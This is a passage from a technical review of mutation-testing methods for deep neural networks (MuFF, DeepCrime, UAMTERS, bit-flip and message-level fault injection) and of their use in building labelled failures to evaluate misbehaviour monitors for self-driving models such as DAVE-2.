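No single ratio suits all five operators. At 1%, the ratio that Ma and colleagues used, any test set exposes the shuffled and inverted mutants of this driving model, while the switched mutants and those with noise survive. MuNN's bias operator never produced a killed mutant on this system or the other four in the study. These results come from steering outputs on recorded images, so they narrow down the settings to try in a simulator but don't show which ones make the car leave the road.

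### MuFF: weaker signals and stable mutants

Kim and colleagues designed MuFF to address two weaknesses of DeepMutation++. One is that its operators change a network abruptly, as blocking and inversion do in the example above. Even Gaussian noise can flip a weight's sign. DeepMutation++ replaces a weight $w$ with $w(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the sign flips whenever $\varepsilon$ falls below −1. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, this happens to about 2.3% of the selected weights. DeepMutation++ also limits the results to between −1 and 1, which Kim and colleagues suspect makes some mutants too similar to the original to kill.

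MuFF's two operators only shrink weights. The *weight inhibitor* picks a share $\rho$ of all weights at random and replaces each with

$$w' = w(1-\lambda), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The *neuron inhibitor* picks a share of the neurons and shrinks only their outgoing weights. At $\lambda = 1$ it has the same effect as blocking. At $\lambda = 0.5$, neuron 1 in the example would have an outgoing weight of 2, and the car would steer 4 degrees into a right-hand bend instead of 8. A car that turns half as sharply as it should may get through a gentle bend and fail in a tight one, so researchers have some control over where the failure happens by choosing $\lambda$.

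The other weakness is that the same operator can give very different results. Kim and colleagues applied sign inversion twice to one trained digit classifier, and the accuracies of the two resulting networks differed by 44 percentage points. MuFF therefore treats a mutant as a group of networks and checks whether their average performance is stable. It begins with 20 separately trained copies of the original, applies the operator once to each, and computes the relative standard error

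$$\mathrm{RSE} = \frac{s}{\mu\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the performance measure over the $N$ damaged networks and $s$ its standard deviation. The mutant is stable if the result is below 5%. Otherwise MuFF damages each original again, which adds 20 networks, and continues up to a limit of 100.

Suppose the first 20 networks have a mean loss of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The relative standard error is 6.7%, so the check fails. If 20 more networks leave the mean and standard deviation unchanged, the relative standard error falls to 4.7% and the mutant passes.

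This check is part of a binary search for $\lambda$. Like DeepCrime's search, it moves towards the mildest detectable fault. It keeps $\rho$ fixed at 5% for the weight inhibitor. If a setting is unstable even with 100 networks, MuFF tries a smaller $\lambda$. MuFF stores every stable mutant that the training images kill.

On the driving model, the weight inhibitor needed 21 networks on average to produce a stable mutant and the neuron inhibitor needed 29. Gaussian noise needed 84, the fewest of any DeepMutation++ weight or neuron operator. Six of the eight DeepMutation++ operators produced no driving mutant that was both stable and killable. These six include blocking, shuffling and inversion, although Jahangirova and Tonella killed mutants from all three. They used different criteria, comparing the mutants' steering outputs directly with those of the originals and not requiring a stable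 average.

Kim and colleagues also measured *sensitivity*, how far a mutation score falls when a weak test set replaces a strong one. MuFF's operators averaged 89% on the driving model, against 40% for DeepMutation++ and 50% for DeepCrime. This is good evidence that MuFF's mutants can be used to distinguish strong test sets from weak ones, but it is little evidence about their value for evaluating monitors.

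Stability also matters less for monitors than for test sets. An operator that produces one harmless driving model and one that crashes has an unstable average, but the second model still supplies a failure. Its designers would need to publish the damaged networks, since applying the operator again would produce different ones. MuFF's stored mutants could also be useful, because the search saves stronger mutants on the way to the mildest. Researchers could also change the search criterion to find the smallest $\lambda$ at which the car leaves the road within a lap.

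Kim and colleagues compared the distributions of neurons' activation values in different mutants and found that MuFF's mutants resembled each other more than they resembled DeepCrime's. A monitor that detects the internal activity typical of inhibited neurons might therefore do well on many MuFF mutants but miss failures from training faults, which Ahmed and colleagues found to be better represented by pre-training mutants.

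### What the speed figures compare

The claim that MuFF is 61 times faster than DeepCrime refers to the average time to generate one mutant across four systems. The factor ranged from 6 for a small digit classifier to 132 for a network that estimates where a person is looking. It was 55 for the driving model, where MuFF took about 12 minutes and DeepCrime about 11 hours. DeepMutation++ took 44 seconds on that model, but it does not check for stability or search for a suitable setting.

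The factor of 150 comes from Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, who timed the whole mutation analysis, including both generating the mutants and running samples of images on them. The analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. They used a single small digit classifier because repeating the comparison on larger networks would have taken too much computation.

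Neither figure includes driving time. A lap in the simulator takes about the same time whichever tool made the mutant, so the overall saving in a monitor evaluation is smaller than either factor. The saving is greatest when researchers have to discard many mutants before they find a few that drive for a while and then fail.

### Faults at prediction time

The operators described so far leave the network with a fixed defect. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the network's predictions random, to imitate the erratic behaviour of a network that is uncertain, for instance because it had too little training data. It tests robots that use neural networks to detect objects. Random predictions widen the meaning of "fault", since the stored weights remain correct and the defect lies in how the network computes its answer.

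The first UAMTERS operator keeps dropout active while the robot works, although dropout normally stops after training. Its *mutation ratio* is the probability that any given neuron is off during a prediction. The other operator switches off blocks of neighbouring values in the network's feature maps, with separate settings for dropout rate and block size. Blocks suit object detectors because neighbouring values carry similar information, so a network can often make up for the loss of a single value. Both operators can make the network's answer vary between predictions on the same image, whereas a network trained with DeepCrime's dropout operator gives the same answer each time.

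An object detector returns a set of boxes with labels, so Lu and colleagues had to define what counts as a difference. Two detections match if they have the same label and the area their boxes share is more than half of the total area they cover. An object that only the original detects is a *miss*, and one that only the mutant detects is a *ghost*. Suppose the original finds ten objects and the mutant finds eight of them plus one ghost. The score for misses is then 2 out of 10, and the combined score is 3 out of 11, since 11 objects appear in at least one of the outputs.

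Lu and colleagues also scored test sets by the change in the network's uncertainty, measured for example by how much its predicted labels vary between repeated runs. They report that their scores distinguished the test sets better than the conventional mutation score did across three robot case studies with seven networks and eight test sets. The study did not include a car or evaluate a monitor.

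In a driving model, these faults would probably have very different effects from blocked neurons. In the earlier three-neuron layer, neuron 1 contributes 8 degrees in a right-hand bend. With a mutation ratio of 0.2, it is off for about one image in five. Dropout usually scales up the remaining outputs to compensate, so the neuron contributes 10 degrees on the other four images and still averages 8. The steering fluctuates, but the car may well get round the bend, whereas the mutant with neuron 1 blocked never turns. To make the car leave the road, researchers might need a ratio so high that the car drives badly from the start.

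The evaluation could also be circular. Dropout during prediction is an established way to measure a network's uncertainty, by running the network several times on the same image and checking how much its predictions differ. A monitor that works this way would measure the same kind of variation that the operator injects. It might raise the alarm throughout the drive, whether or not the car was in danger, and evaluators could mistake this for good recall.

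### Bit flips in hardware

Hardware can damage a network even if its developers made no mistake. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes software fault injection, which includes mutation testing, from hardware fault injection, which simulates failing equipment or disturbances from the environment. A typical hardware fault is a bit flip, in which radiation or a defective memory chip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

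Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The effect of flipping a bit depends heavily on its position. If the outgoing weight of neuron 1 is 4, flipping the sign bit makes it −4, and the car steers 8 degrees to the left in a right-hand bend. Flipping the highest exponent bit reduces the weight to about $10^{-38}$, which in effect blocks the neuron. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than a millionth.

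Most weights in a trained network are much smaller than 4, and for them flipping the highest exponent bit is more dangerous. The flip turns a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If the neuron whose output is multiplied by this weight responds only to right-hand bends, its output is zero everywhere else, so the changed weight has no effect there. The car would drive normally until the first right-hand bend, then swerve as far as the steering allows.

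Such a sudden failure leaves a monitor almost no time to warn. Most flips would have no noticeable effect, because 23 of the 32 bits change a weight by at most half, and a driving model has hundreds of thousands of weights. Random bit flips are therefore likely to produce many harmless mutants, a few with severe failures, and little in between. A flip in a stored weight lasts until the computer reloads the network, while a flip in an intermediate result affects only one image.

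Bit flips also call for different protection. Malfunctioning electronics fall under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, not SOTIF. A simple check for impossibly large values could catch the huge weight in the example without examining the road. A monitor that detects bit flips may therefore be no better at detecting the effects of poor training.

### Faults in messages between modules

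Faults can also be injected into the messages between modules of a driving system. In Apollo and Autoware, the perception module publishes a list of the objects around the car, and the planning module uses this list to choose a path. Shin (2026) argues that many accidents arise from interactions between modules, so mutating one network or one module's code is not enough to test the whole system. He proposes *Safety-Aware Mutation Testing*, which alters these messages. A mutation operator could delete a detected vehicle, add a phantom one, or shift the box around a pedestrian.

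Each fault can have a start and end time. For example, an operator could hide an obstacle from the planning module from two to three seconds into a simulation. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 14 metres in that time. If the obstacle is far ahead, the car only brakes a little late, but if it is close, the car may hit it.

Shin wants to derive the operators from hazard analysis instead of inventing arbitrary changes to the data. He suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers start from what the vehicle must never do, then identify the control actions that could lead to it and the conditions that could cause those actions. For example, the planning module might receive no data about the vehicle in front. The matching operator intercepts the messages from perception to planning and removes that vehicle, with settings for when and for how long.

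The proposal distinguishes two degrees of killing:

- A test *weakly kills* a mutant if the fault changes the control commands, such as the steering or throttle, but the car is as safe as before.
- A test *strongly kills* a mutant if the fault makes the car violate a safety rule that the original system obeyed in the same scenario.

In the example with the hidden obstacle, late braking is a weak kill and a collision is a strong one. If the fault doesn't change the commands in any test, Shin would treat the mutant as equivalent, at least as an approximation. This could happen in a car that detects obstacles mainly with laser scanners, where losing an object from the camera data may have no effect. If the fault does change the commands in some test, he expects a good test set to include a scenario in which it causes a safety violation.

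Commands are hard to compare because simulators do not always repeat a run exactly. Small differences in timing or rounding can make two runs of the same undamaged system diverge, which looks like a weak kill. Shin therefore suggests repeated runs and statistical thresholds. He also calls for a public collection of real faults in driving systems, which researchers would need to validate the coupling effect in those systems.

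Safety-Aware Mutation Testing is a proposal, and Shin reports no experiments. It aims to decide when a set of driving scenarios is good enough and does not involve monitors. Time-limited faults would still have two practical advantages for evaluating monitors. The system is undamaged before the fault starts, so any alarm in that period is a false alarm, and the known starting time would let researchers measure how quickly the monitor reacts. Strong kills would supply the failures to predict, and weak kills would show whether the monitor also raises alarms over harmless disturbances.

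The idea would need some adaptation for DAVE-2. Shin allows for end-to-end systems if one can identify messages between functionally distinct parts, but DAVE-2 produces no list of objects between image and steering command. That leaves faults such as a frozen camera image or a delayed command, which would test how a monitor handles a faulty connection to a driving model that itself works correctly.

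## When a mutant counts as different from the original

Training DAVE-2 twice with the same program and the same images produces two networks that give slightly different steering angles for almost every image, because the initial weights and the order of the training images are random. Conventional mutation testing treats a different output as proof that the mutant differs from the original. This rule doesn't work for retrained networks, because retraining the original would also change its outputs.

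Simple rules for deciding when a mutant is killed, meaning it counts as different from the original, can fail. Jahangirova and Tonella tried one on a driving model. They counted a mutant as killed if its steering angle was too far from the correct one on at least one image. Every mutant met this condition at all three thresholds they tried, so the rule could not separate strong faults from weak ones.

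One study of image classifiers tested fixed drops in accuracy of 1%, 5% and 10% as thresholds for counting a mutant as different from the original. Randomly relabelling 5% or 10% of one class lowered accuracy by more than 1% in some runs and by less in others, so whether the mutant counted as different depended on the run. The 1% threshold could also be too strict. After 75% of the images of one digit were deleted, a statistical comparison showed a clear difference, but accuracy fell by less than 1% in every run.

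### Twenty trainings against twenty

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of networks instead. The tester trains the original $n$ times and the mutant $n$ times, measures the accuracy or average error of every network on the same test set, and checks whether the two groups differ. (For a post-training operator, the tester applies the operator to each trained original.) DeepCrime uses $n = 20$ and counts a mutant as killed if the comparison meets two conditions:

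1. The p-value is below 0.05. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect.
2. Cohen's $d$ is at least 0.5. This is the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{|\mu_M - \mu_N|}{\sqrt{(s_N^2 + s_M^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_N$ and $s_N$ are the mean and standard deviation for the original networks, and $\mu_M$ and $s_M$ are those for the mutants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Jahangirova and Tonella had required an effect size of only 0.2.

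The following numbers are invented. They describe the average steering error of 20 originals and of 20 networks for each of two mutants.

| Networks | Mean error | Standard deviation | $d$ | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00° | 0.10° | | | |
| Mutant A | 2.09° | 0.12° | 0.81 | 0.014 | killed |
| Mutant B | 2.04° | 0.10° | 0.40 | 0.21 | survived |

Mutant A counts as killed with a large effect, although it steers less than a tenth of a degree worse on average. The effect is large only relative to the small variation between trainings. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen mutant A network will steer better than a randomly chosen original network about 28% of the time.

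With 20 trainings on each side, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations before the p-value falls below 0.05, so the second condition adds nothing. It would matter with 200 trainings on each side, where a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is significant.

The predictions of the mutants in UAMTERS vary randomly between runs, so Lu and colleagues could repeat the predictions instead of the training. They run a mutant many times on the same image and use a binomial test to check whether objects go missing, or ghost objects appear, more often than chance would explain.

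### Killing probability

The statistical test gives one verdict for a whole set of images. To find out which images expose a mutant, Humbatova and colleagues pair each trained original $N_i$ with a trained mutant $M_i$ and count the pairs in which the original handles an image correctly and the mutant does not. The *killing probability* of an image $x$ is the share of such pairs:

$$p_K(x) = \frac{|\{i : N_i(x) \text{ is correct and } M_i(x) \text{ is wrong}\}|}{n}$$

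A steering angle is almost never exactly right, so for continuous outputs a tolerance $\delta$ decides what counts as correct. With $y$ as the recorded angle, a pair counts if

$$|N_i(x) - y| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |M_i(x) - y| \ge \delta.$$

Suppose an image of a sharp bend meets this condition in 9 of 20 pairs. Its estimated killing probability is 0.45, but with only 20 pairs, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.63. Humbatova and colleagues call one killing probability higher than another only if the two intervals do not overlap.

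The choice of the tolerance $\delta$ matters a great deal. For a network that estimates gaze direction, it was set to 5 degrees because the data set varied the angles in steps of that size. The driving data offered no such reference, so $\delta$ was set to 0.3 after an inspection of the original model's predictions. If the angles use the Udacity simulator's scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, this is 7.5 degrees. A network that steers 5 degrees wrong throughout a bend might then have a killing probability of zero on every image, even though its car could leave the road. A single error of 10 degrees would count, although the next command might correct it.

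### Trivial and redundant mutants

Humbatova and colleagues give each mutant a *triviality score*, the average killing probability over all training images. They count a mutant as trivial if its score is 0.90 or more.

Other mutants are superfluous because a harder one makes them so. In conventional mutation testing, mutant $M_1$ *subsumes* mutant $M_2$ if every input that kills $M_1$ also kills $M_2$. Any test set that kills $M_1$ then kills $M_2$ as well, and $M_2$ is *redundant*. For networks, Humbatova and colleagues replace this yes-or-no relation with a probability. They take the images on which the killing probabilities of the two mutants clearly differ, meaning that the confidence intervals $[l_1, h_1]$ and $[l_2, h_2]$ do not overlap, and calculate the share on which $M_1$ is harder to kill:

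$$p_S = \frac{|\{x : h_1 < l_2\}|}{|\{x : h_1 < l_2 \text{ or } l_1 > h_2\}|}$$

If the two mutants clearly differ on 500 images and $M_1$ has the lower killing probability on 480 of them, $p_S$ is 0.96. This estimate counts as reliable only if its margin of error is at most 0.05.

On the driving model, 37 of the 40 killed mutants were redundant. Without one very mild mutant, which had 18.75% wrong labels, only seven would have been redundant. Removing redundant mutants saves work when the aim is to grade test images, but it could leave a monitor evaluation with no failures, because the mild mutant that subsumes the others may never drive off the road.

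### A mutation score for networks

The conventional mutation score counts non-equivalent mutants, but an operator that deletes training data has no natural list of mutants to count, because any percentage gives a new one. Humbatova and colleagues therefore measure ranges of settings. They also need a substitute for the set of non-equivalent mutants, and they use the settings that the training images can kill, on the grounds that a network is most sensitive to the images it learned from. If $K_{\text{test}}$ and $K_{\text{train}}$ are the settings killed by the test set and the training set, the score for one operator is

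$$MS = \frac{|K_{\text{test}} \cap K_{\text{train}}|}{|K_{\text{train}}|}.$$

In the paper's example, the training set kills every mutant with 5% to 99% of the data deleted, and the test set kills those with 25% to 99% deleted. The score is the width of the test set's range divided by the width of the training set's, which is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. The overall score is the average across operators.

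This score depends on where the range ends. Most developers would notice if they lost 99% of their data. If the range ended at 50%, the same test set would score 0.25/0.45, or 0.56.

A surviving mutant may still be easy to expose with other images. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that searches for new inputs that the originals handle correctly and the mutants get wrong. The researchers applied it to DeepCrime mutants that the existing test sets had missed. The new inputs improved the test sets' ability to kill mutants by 63% on average. When the researchers left one mutant out of the search, the enlarged test set still killed it 82% of the time. They worked with handwritten digits and images of eyes, but the same should hold for driving. A mutant that survives on one recording may fail badly on a road that isn't in that recording.

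### DeepCrime on five systems

Humbatova and colleagues tested DeepCrime on a digit classifier, a speaker recogniser, a film recommender, the gaze estimator and the driving model. Twenty of the 24 operators applied to at least one system, and 18 of these produced at least one killed mutant. The other two, removing the validation set and changing the dropout rate, produced none. Across all systems, the training data killed 280 of 670 settings, and only 13 were trivial.

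Nine of the 13 trivial settings were for the driving model. Eight of these changed the loss function and one changed the optimiser. The table lists all seven operators that produced killed mutants of this model.

| Operator | Share of settings killed | Average triviality score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 81% | 0.06 |
| Deleted training data | 87% | 0.07 |
| Lower learning rate | 56% | 0.10 |
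| Fewer epochs | 88% | 0.11 |
| Overlapping classes | 97% | 0.13 |
| Changed optimiser | 33% | 0.35 |
| Changed loss function | 75% | 0.65 |

Most of these operators do damage that shows on few images. When training data was deleted, for example, an average image exposed the mutant in only about 7% of the pairs. Changing the loss function usually ruins the network, which suggests that the car it drives would leave the road almost at once.

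Humbatova and colleagues compared how sensitive DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ are to a weaker test set. They left out the film recommender because DeepMutation++ does not apply to it. For the driving model, the strong set was all 2,432 test images, and the weak set was the 1,000 images on which the error varied most between the 20 originals. DeepCrime's score fell from 0.77 to 0, a sensitivity of 100%, while DeepMutation++'s score fell from 0.198 to 0.191, a sensitivity of 3%. DeepCrime was also more sensitive on the other three systems, at 33% to 88%, compared with 14% to 27% for DeepMutation++.

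Each tool had its own scoring rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mutants. DeepMutation++ calculates the share of mutants that each input kills and averages those shares, whereas DeepCrime applies the statistical test to the whole set of inputs. Kim and colleagues later measured a lead of only ten percentage points for DeepCrime on the driving model, so the size of its lead seems to depend heavily on how it is measured.

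### Verdicts that change with the networks

Twenty trainings give a more reliable verdict than one, but the verdict can still change with another twenty. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They trained 200 copies of the digit classifier and 200 copies of each of five mutants made by deleting part of the training data. They repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random and applied DeepCrime's test. As a control, they compared originals with other originals.

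| Training data deleted | Draws with the verdict "killed" | Verdict on DeepCrime's own networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | |
| 3.12% | 13% | survived |
| 9.29% | 45% | killed |
| 12.38% | 47% | survived |
| 18.57% | 85% | killed |
| 30.93% | 100% | killed |

The 6% rate for healthy networks is close to what we should expect, since a test with a significance level of 0.05 produces a false alarm in about one of 20 comparisons, and the effect size condition does not lower that rate with groups of 20. The middle rows are a more serious problem. At 9% to 12% deleted, the test counts the mutant as killed about half the time, and on DeepCrime's published networks the weaker fault was killed while the stronger one survived.

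This also makes DeepCrime's binary search less reliable, because it looks for the mildest killed setting, and verdicts are least reliable near that point. For the driving model, the search placed the boundary between 9.3% and 12.4% of the images deleted, but another set of 20 trainings might well have moved it.

Tambon and colleagues propose *probabilistic mutation testing*, which estimates how likely a mutant is to be killed. It works in four steps:

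1. Train 200 originals and 200 mutants.
2. Draw 20 of each at random, apply DeepCrime's test, and repeat this 100 times. Let $k$ be the number of draws that kill the mutant.
3. Treat each draw as a coin toss with an unknown probability $\pi$ of "killed". If every value of $\pi$ was equally plausible beforehand, the draws give it the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+k,\ 101-k)$. With $k = 47$, this centres on about 0.47.
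4. Repeat the procedure on 100 random resamples of the trained networks and average the resulting distributions, which allows for the luck of having trained these particular 200.

Tambon and colleagues divide the averaged distribution's distance from that of a mutant that always survives by its distance from that of a mutant that is always killed. A ratio above 1 favours a kill, but they suggest 1.15 as a cautious minimum. Healthy networks compared with each other scored at most about 0.82. In the deletion experiment, the two borderline mutants both scored 1.00, and the mutant with 18.57% deleted scored 1.05. Only the mutant with 30.93% deleted exceeded the suggested minimum, with a score of more than 2.

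The method treats borderline mutants consistently but requires ten times as many training runs. Tambon and colleagues found that the error was small with 190 networks, and that at any given sample size it was largest for borderline mutants, where the extra precision matters most. They did not test the driving model, and chose their systems partly to limit computing time. Someone who has trained 200 networks of each kind could also just report the difference in mean accuracy with its margin of error, which is easier to interpret than a ratio of distances.

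### Whether training data is program or test

A more basic objection concerns what these tools mutate. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) compares training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the trained network is the program, and the training data is the test suite, since each image comes with the answer the network should give.

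An operator that deletes or relabels training data therefore changes the tests rather than the program, whereas mutation testing is supposed to change the program. Operators that change the network's structure before training are ambiguous, because the developer's code could be either the program or a specification from which the training algorithm produces the program. Only operators applied after training clearly change the program, but Panichella and Liem doubt that these are realistic, since a training algorithm follows a fixed procedure and would never duplicate a layer.

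They also doubt that the two classical hypotheses apply to deep learning. The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that a program is close to a correct one, but nobody can say what the correct network is. A perfect fit to the training data is a sign of overfitting, and even a perfect score on test data does not guarantee the intended behaviour. The coupling effect assumes that one can tell simple faults from complex ones, which is difficult when retraining without any mutation can change every weight in a network and adding noise to a few pixels may make no noticeable difference. They ask researchers to state what the program is and what the tests are, to find out what makes a mutant small, and to work with experts on realistic faults.

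Tambon and colleagues reply that training data is a crucial part of a network's specification because it determines what the network learns, while test data is only used to evaluate what it has learned. They therefore consider changing the training data similar to changing the program. This seems right for driving models. Deleting every sharp bend from the training data changes how the car steers, but deleting them from the test data has no effect on the car. Their statistical method also partly addresses the question about small mutants, because it compares a mutation's effect with the variation that retraining causes anyway.

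The reply does not settle everything, because DeepCrime mutates the training data and also uses it as the standard for scoring test sets. Panichella and Liem complain about this kind of blurring of roles. DeepCrime, which appeared later the same year, partly meets their request for realistic faults by taking its operators from reported mistakes.

The dispute over whether training data is a program, a specification or a test suite hardly matters for evaluating monitors, because the damaged networks are not used to grade a test set. The doubts about realism still apply, because a monitor that recognises only artificial damage would be of little use on the road.

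### Choosing mutants for a monitor

The killing test is a poor entry requirement for a monitor evaluation because it compares the averages of two groups, whereas a monitor watches one network. The test would admit mutant A from the invented example, whose cars may never leave the road, and could reject a mutant that fails in only one bend. Researchers should instead select individual networks by how they drive. They should also test how the retrained originals drive, because if some of those leave the road too, a mutant's failure may have nothing to do with the injected fault.

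Killing probabilities can help researchers decide which mutants are worth simulating. Suppose two mutants both have a triviality score of 0.07. One has a killing probability of 0.07 on every image. The other has a killing probability of 0.7 on the 10% of images that show sharp bends and zero on the rest. The second is more promising, because its car should drive normally until it reaches a sharp bend. Researchers can check this on recorded images in minutes, though the tolerance $\delta$ may have to be tighter than 0.3 to reveal small, persistent errors.

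Being hard to kill is not a reason to prefer a mutant for this purpose. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, separate this quality from resemblance to a real fault. They measure a mutant's resistance as

$$IQ_m = (1 - S_m)\left(1 - \frac{\sum_x p_m(x)\, C(x)}{\sum_x p_m(x)}\right),$$

where $p_m(x)$ is the mutant's killing probability on input $x$, $S_m$ is its average over all inputs, and $C(x)$ is the average killing probability of $x$ across all mutants. A mutant scores high if few inputs expose it and those inputs expose few other mutants. For resemblance, they compare which inputs expose the mutant and which expose a network with a real fault.

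On three collections of real faults, resistant mutants were not consistently more or less realistic than others. In one collection, about a quarter of the mutants fell into each combination of high or low resistance and high or low realism. Searching for the most resistant mutants therefore does not lead to realistic ones, and when the goal is to evaluate a monitor, it probably leads to mutants that keep the car on the road.

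Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues then kept only the kinds of settings that often produced mutants above the median on both measures. On a fourth collection, this more than halved the number of mutants, from 4,939 to 2,194, but raised the share that scored high on both measures only from 22% to 27%. They trained each network only five times and studied only classifiers, and they warn that the selection may not transfer to models that predict numbers. For example, it drops the operator that changes the number of epochs, which produced killed mutants across 88% of its range on the driving model. Using this approach to reduce the number of training runs for a driving model would require repeating the selection with driving data and replacing resistance with a measure of how long the car stays on the road.

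## Turning mutated driving models into labelled failures

To evaluate ThirdEye, a monitor that tracks which parts of the camera image influence the steering, Stocco and colleagues took mutated DAVE-2 networks from the collection published with DeepCrime, discarded those that failed consistently in sunshine, and kept 20 one-lap runs. The paper gives no numerical threshold for consistent failure, so another team might discard different networks.

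### The retained mutants

*ASE 2022* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), a copy of the study's repository on another user's GitHub account, lists 18 mutants from five operators. The paper mentions 20 selected mutants, so the list is probably incomplete.

| Operator | Settings | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed activation function | exponential, hard sigmoid, ReLU, SELU, sigmoid, softmax, softsign, tanh | 8 |
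| Changed dropout rate | 0.125, 0.25, 0.75, 1.0 | 4 |
| Added weight regularisation | L1, L2, both | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 12.5%, 25% | 2 |
| Changed loss function | mean absolute error | 1 |

Weight regularisation penalises large weights during training, using either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). Each entry in the list appears to represent one of the 20 networks that DeepCrime's designers trained for that setting. The list contains no mutants with deleted training data, a lower learning rate or fewer epochs.

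Of the 18 listed mutants, 16 come from settings that survived DeepCrime's killing test. Humbatova and colleagues killed no driving mutants with a changed activation function, a changed dropout rate or added regularisation, and none with less than 18.75% wrong labels. The 20 mutant runs still produced about 230 failures. The other two listed mutants and the two unlisted ones can hardly have caused all of these in four laps, so some networks must have left the road even though the test did not distinguish their settings from the original.

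The injected faults may not explain all of these failures. DeepCrime's driving model learned from 9,792 images. The undamaged model in the ThirdEye study came from an earlier study, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella). That study's data set has more than 32,000 images of sunny driving, according to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). In the ThirdEye study, Stocco and colleagues do not mention any drives by DeepCrime's unmutated networks. If those networks also sometimes leave the road, some of the "mutant" failures come from the smaller training set.

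### Small errors that leave the road

Another explanation is that the killing test compares average errors on stored images, which predict driving performance poorly. For example, two networks might each steer a car with a wheelbase of 2.5 metres at 30 miles an hour, receiving 15 images a second.

Network A steers four degrees too far left on one image and four degrees too far right on the next, for the whole lap. Each error turns the car by about 1.4 degrees before the next one turns it back, so the car stays in its lane. Network B steers perfectly except in one bend, which makes up 2% of the recording. The bend requires three degrees of steering, but the network steers straight ahead. After one second in the bend, the car is almost two metres off its path. Only network B leaves the road, although its average error is 0.06 degrees and network A's is 4 degrees.

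Stored images also rarely show a car out of position, so a mutant can match the original model on all of them and still be unable to recover once it drifts to the side. Conversely, a mutant that takes a different line through bends than the human driver did has large errors on the stored images, even if its line is safe.

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, cite Codevilla and colleagues' finding that two models with similar errors on stored images can differ substantially in how well they drive. Their own mutation results are consistent with this. When they used DeepMutation++ to add noise to 3% of a DAVE-2 model's weights, the model drove visibly worse in the simulator. Jahangirova and Tonella had earlier needed a noise setting of 25% to kill a driving mutant using recorded images, but that study used its own version of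 the operator, so the two settings may not be comparable.

### From frames to failures

The simulator flags every frame as on or off the track, so nobody has to judge the recordings by eye. Stocco and colleagues assess each failure in a lap separately. They exclude the frames flagged as off the track, because an alarm at that point is too late to predict the failure, and check whether the monitor raised an alarm in a one-second *detection window* before the failure. They repeat this check with the window placed one, two and three seconds ahead of the failure.

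Suppose a mutant misses a bend 40 seconds into its lap, and the simulator records 15 frames a second:

- **Before 37 seconds:** The car is on the track, perhaps already unsteady. An alarm here does not count as a prediction of this failure.
- **37 to 38 seconds (frames 555 to 569):** This is the window for a warning three seconds ahead. At its start, the car has about 40 metres left to drive before it leaves the track.
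- **38 to 39 seconds (frames 570 to 584):** This is the two-second window, which starts 27 metres before the failure.
- **39 to 40 seconds (frames 585 to 599):** This is the one-second window, which starts 13 metres before the failure. The car is probably already heading for the edge.
- **From 40 seconds (frame 600):** The car is off the track, and the evaluation ignores these frames until the simulator has put it back on the road.

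The timeline assumes that the window keeps its length and moves back from the failure, as Stocco and colleagues describe. Grewal and colleagues, who adopted the procedure, refer to "window sizes" from one to three seconds, which could mean longer windows that all end at the failure. Their results fit a moving window better, because with a fixed alarm threshold a longer window would include at least as many alarms, but their monitors generally predicted fewer failures at three seconds than at one.

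Stocco and colleagues take either the highest or the average of the monitor's scores within a window and compare it with the monitor's alarm threshold. A score above the threshold counts as a correct prediction, and one below it as a missed failure. They measure false alarms on nominal driving. Their conference slides show a "nominal window" well before the failure, in which an alarm is false and the absence of one is correct.

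They justify stopping at three seconds by citing earlier work with the simulator, which judged that long enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour, the car's constant cruising speed. They also cite studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash, which considered warnings of half a second to three seconds adequate.

The first reason is plausible for an attentive driver. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 20 metres in that time and about 13 more while braking hard on a dry road, so the car would stop within the 40 metres that a three-second warning allows. With a one-second warning, the car would leave the road before the driver touched the brake. A driver who had stopped watching the road might need more than three seconds. The seat belt studies are weaker support, because a belt only has to tighten before the crash, whereas a driver has to prevent it. The dataset cannot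 show whether drivers would react in time, because no one acts on the alarms in these recordings.

### 349 failures or 265

The dataset combines the mutants' runs with drives by the undamaged model.

| Runs | Number of laps | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants in sunshine | 20 | about 230 (66%) |
| Undamaged model in severe weather or darkness | 21 | about 119 (34%), together with the milder weather |
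| Undamaged model in milder weather | 30 | |
| Undamaged model in sunshine | 3 | used for the alarm threshold |

The total is 349 failures, although the paper's introduction gives it as more than 350. The severe runs come from the earlier study by Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella. Some combine a day-night cycle with rain, snow or fog, and the light differs greatly from that in the sunny training images. For the milder runs, Stocco and colleagues left the light unchanged and added rain, fog or snow at ten intensities from 10% to 100%.

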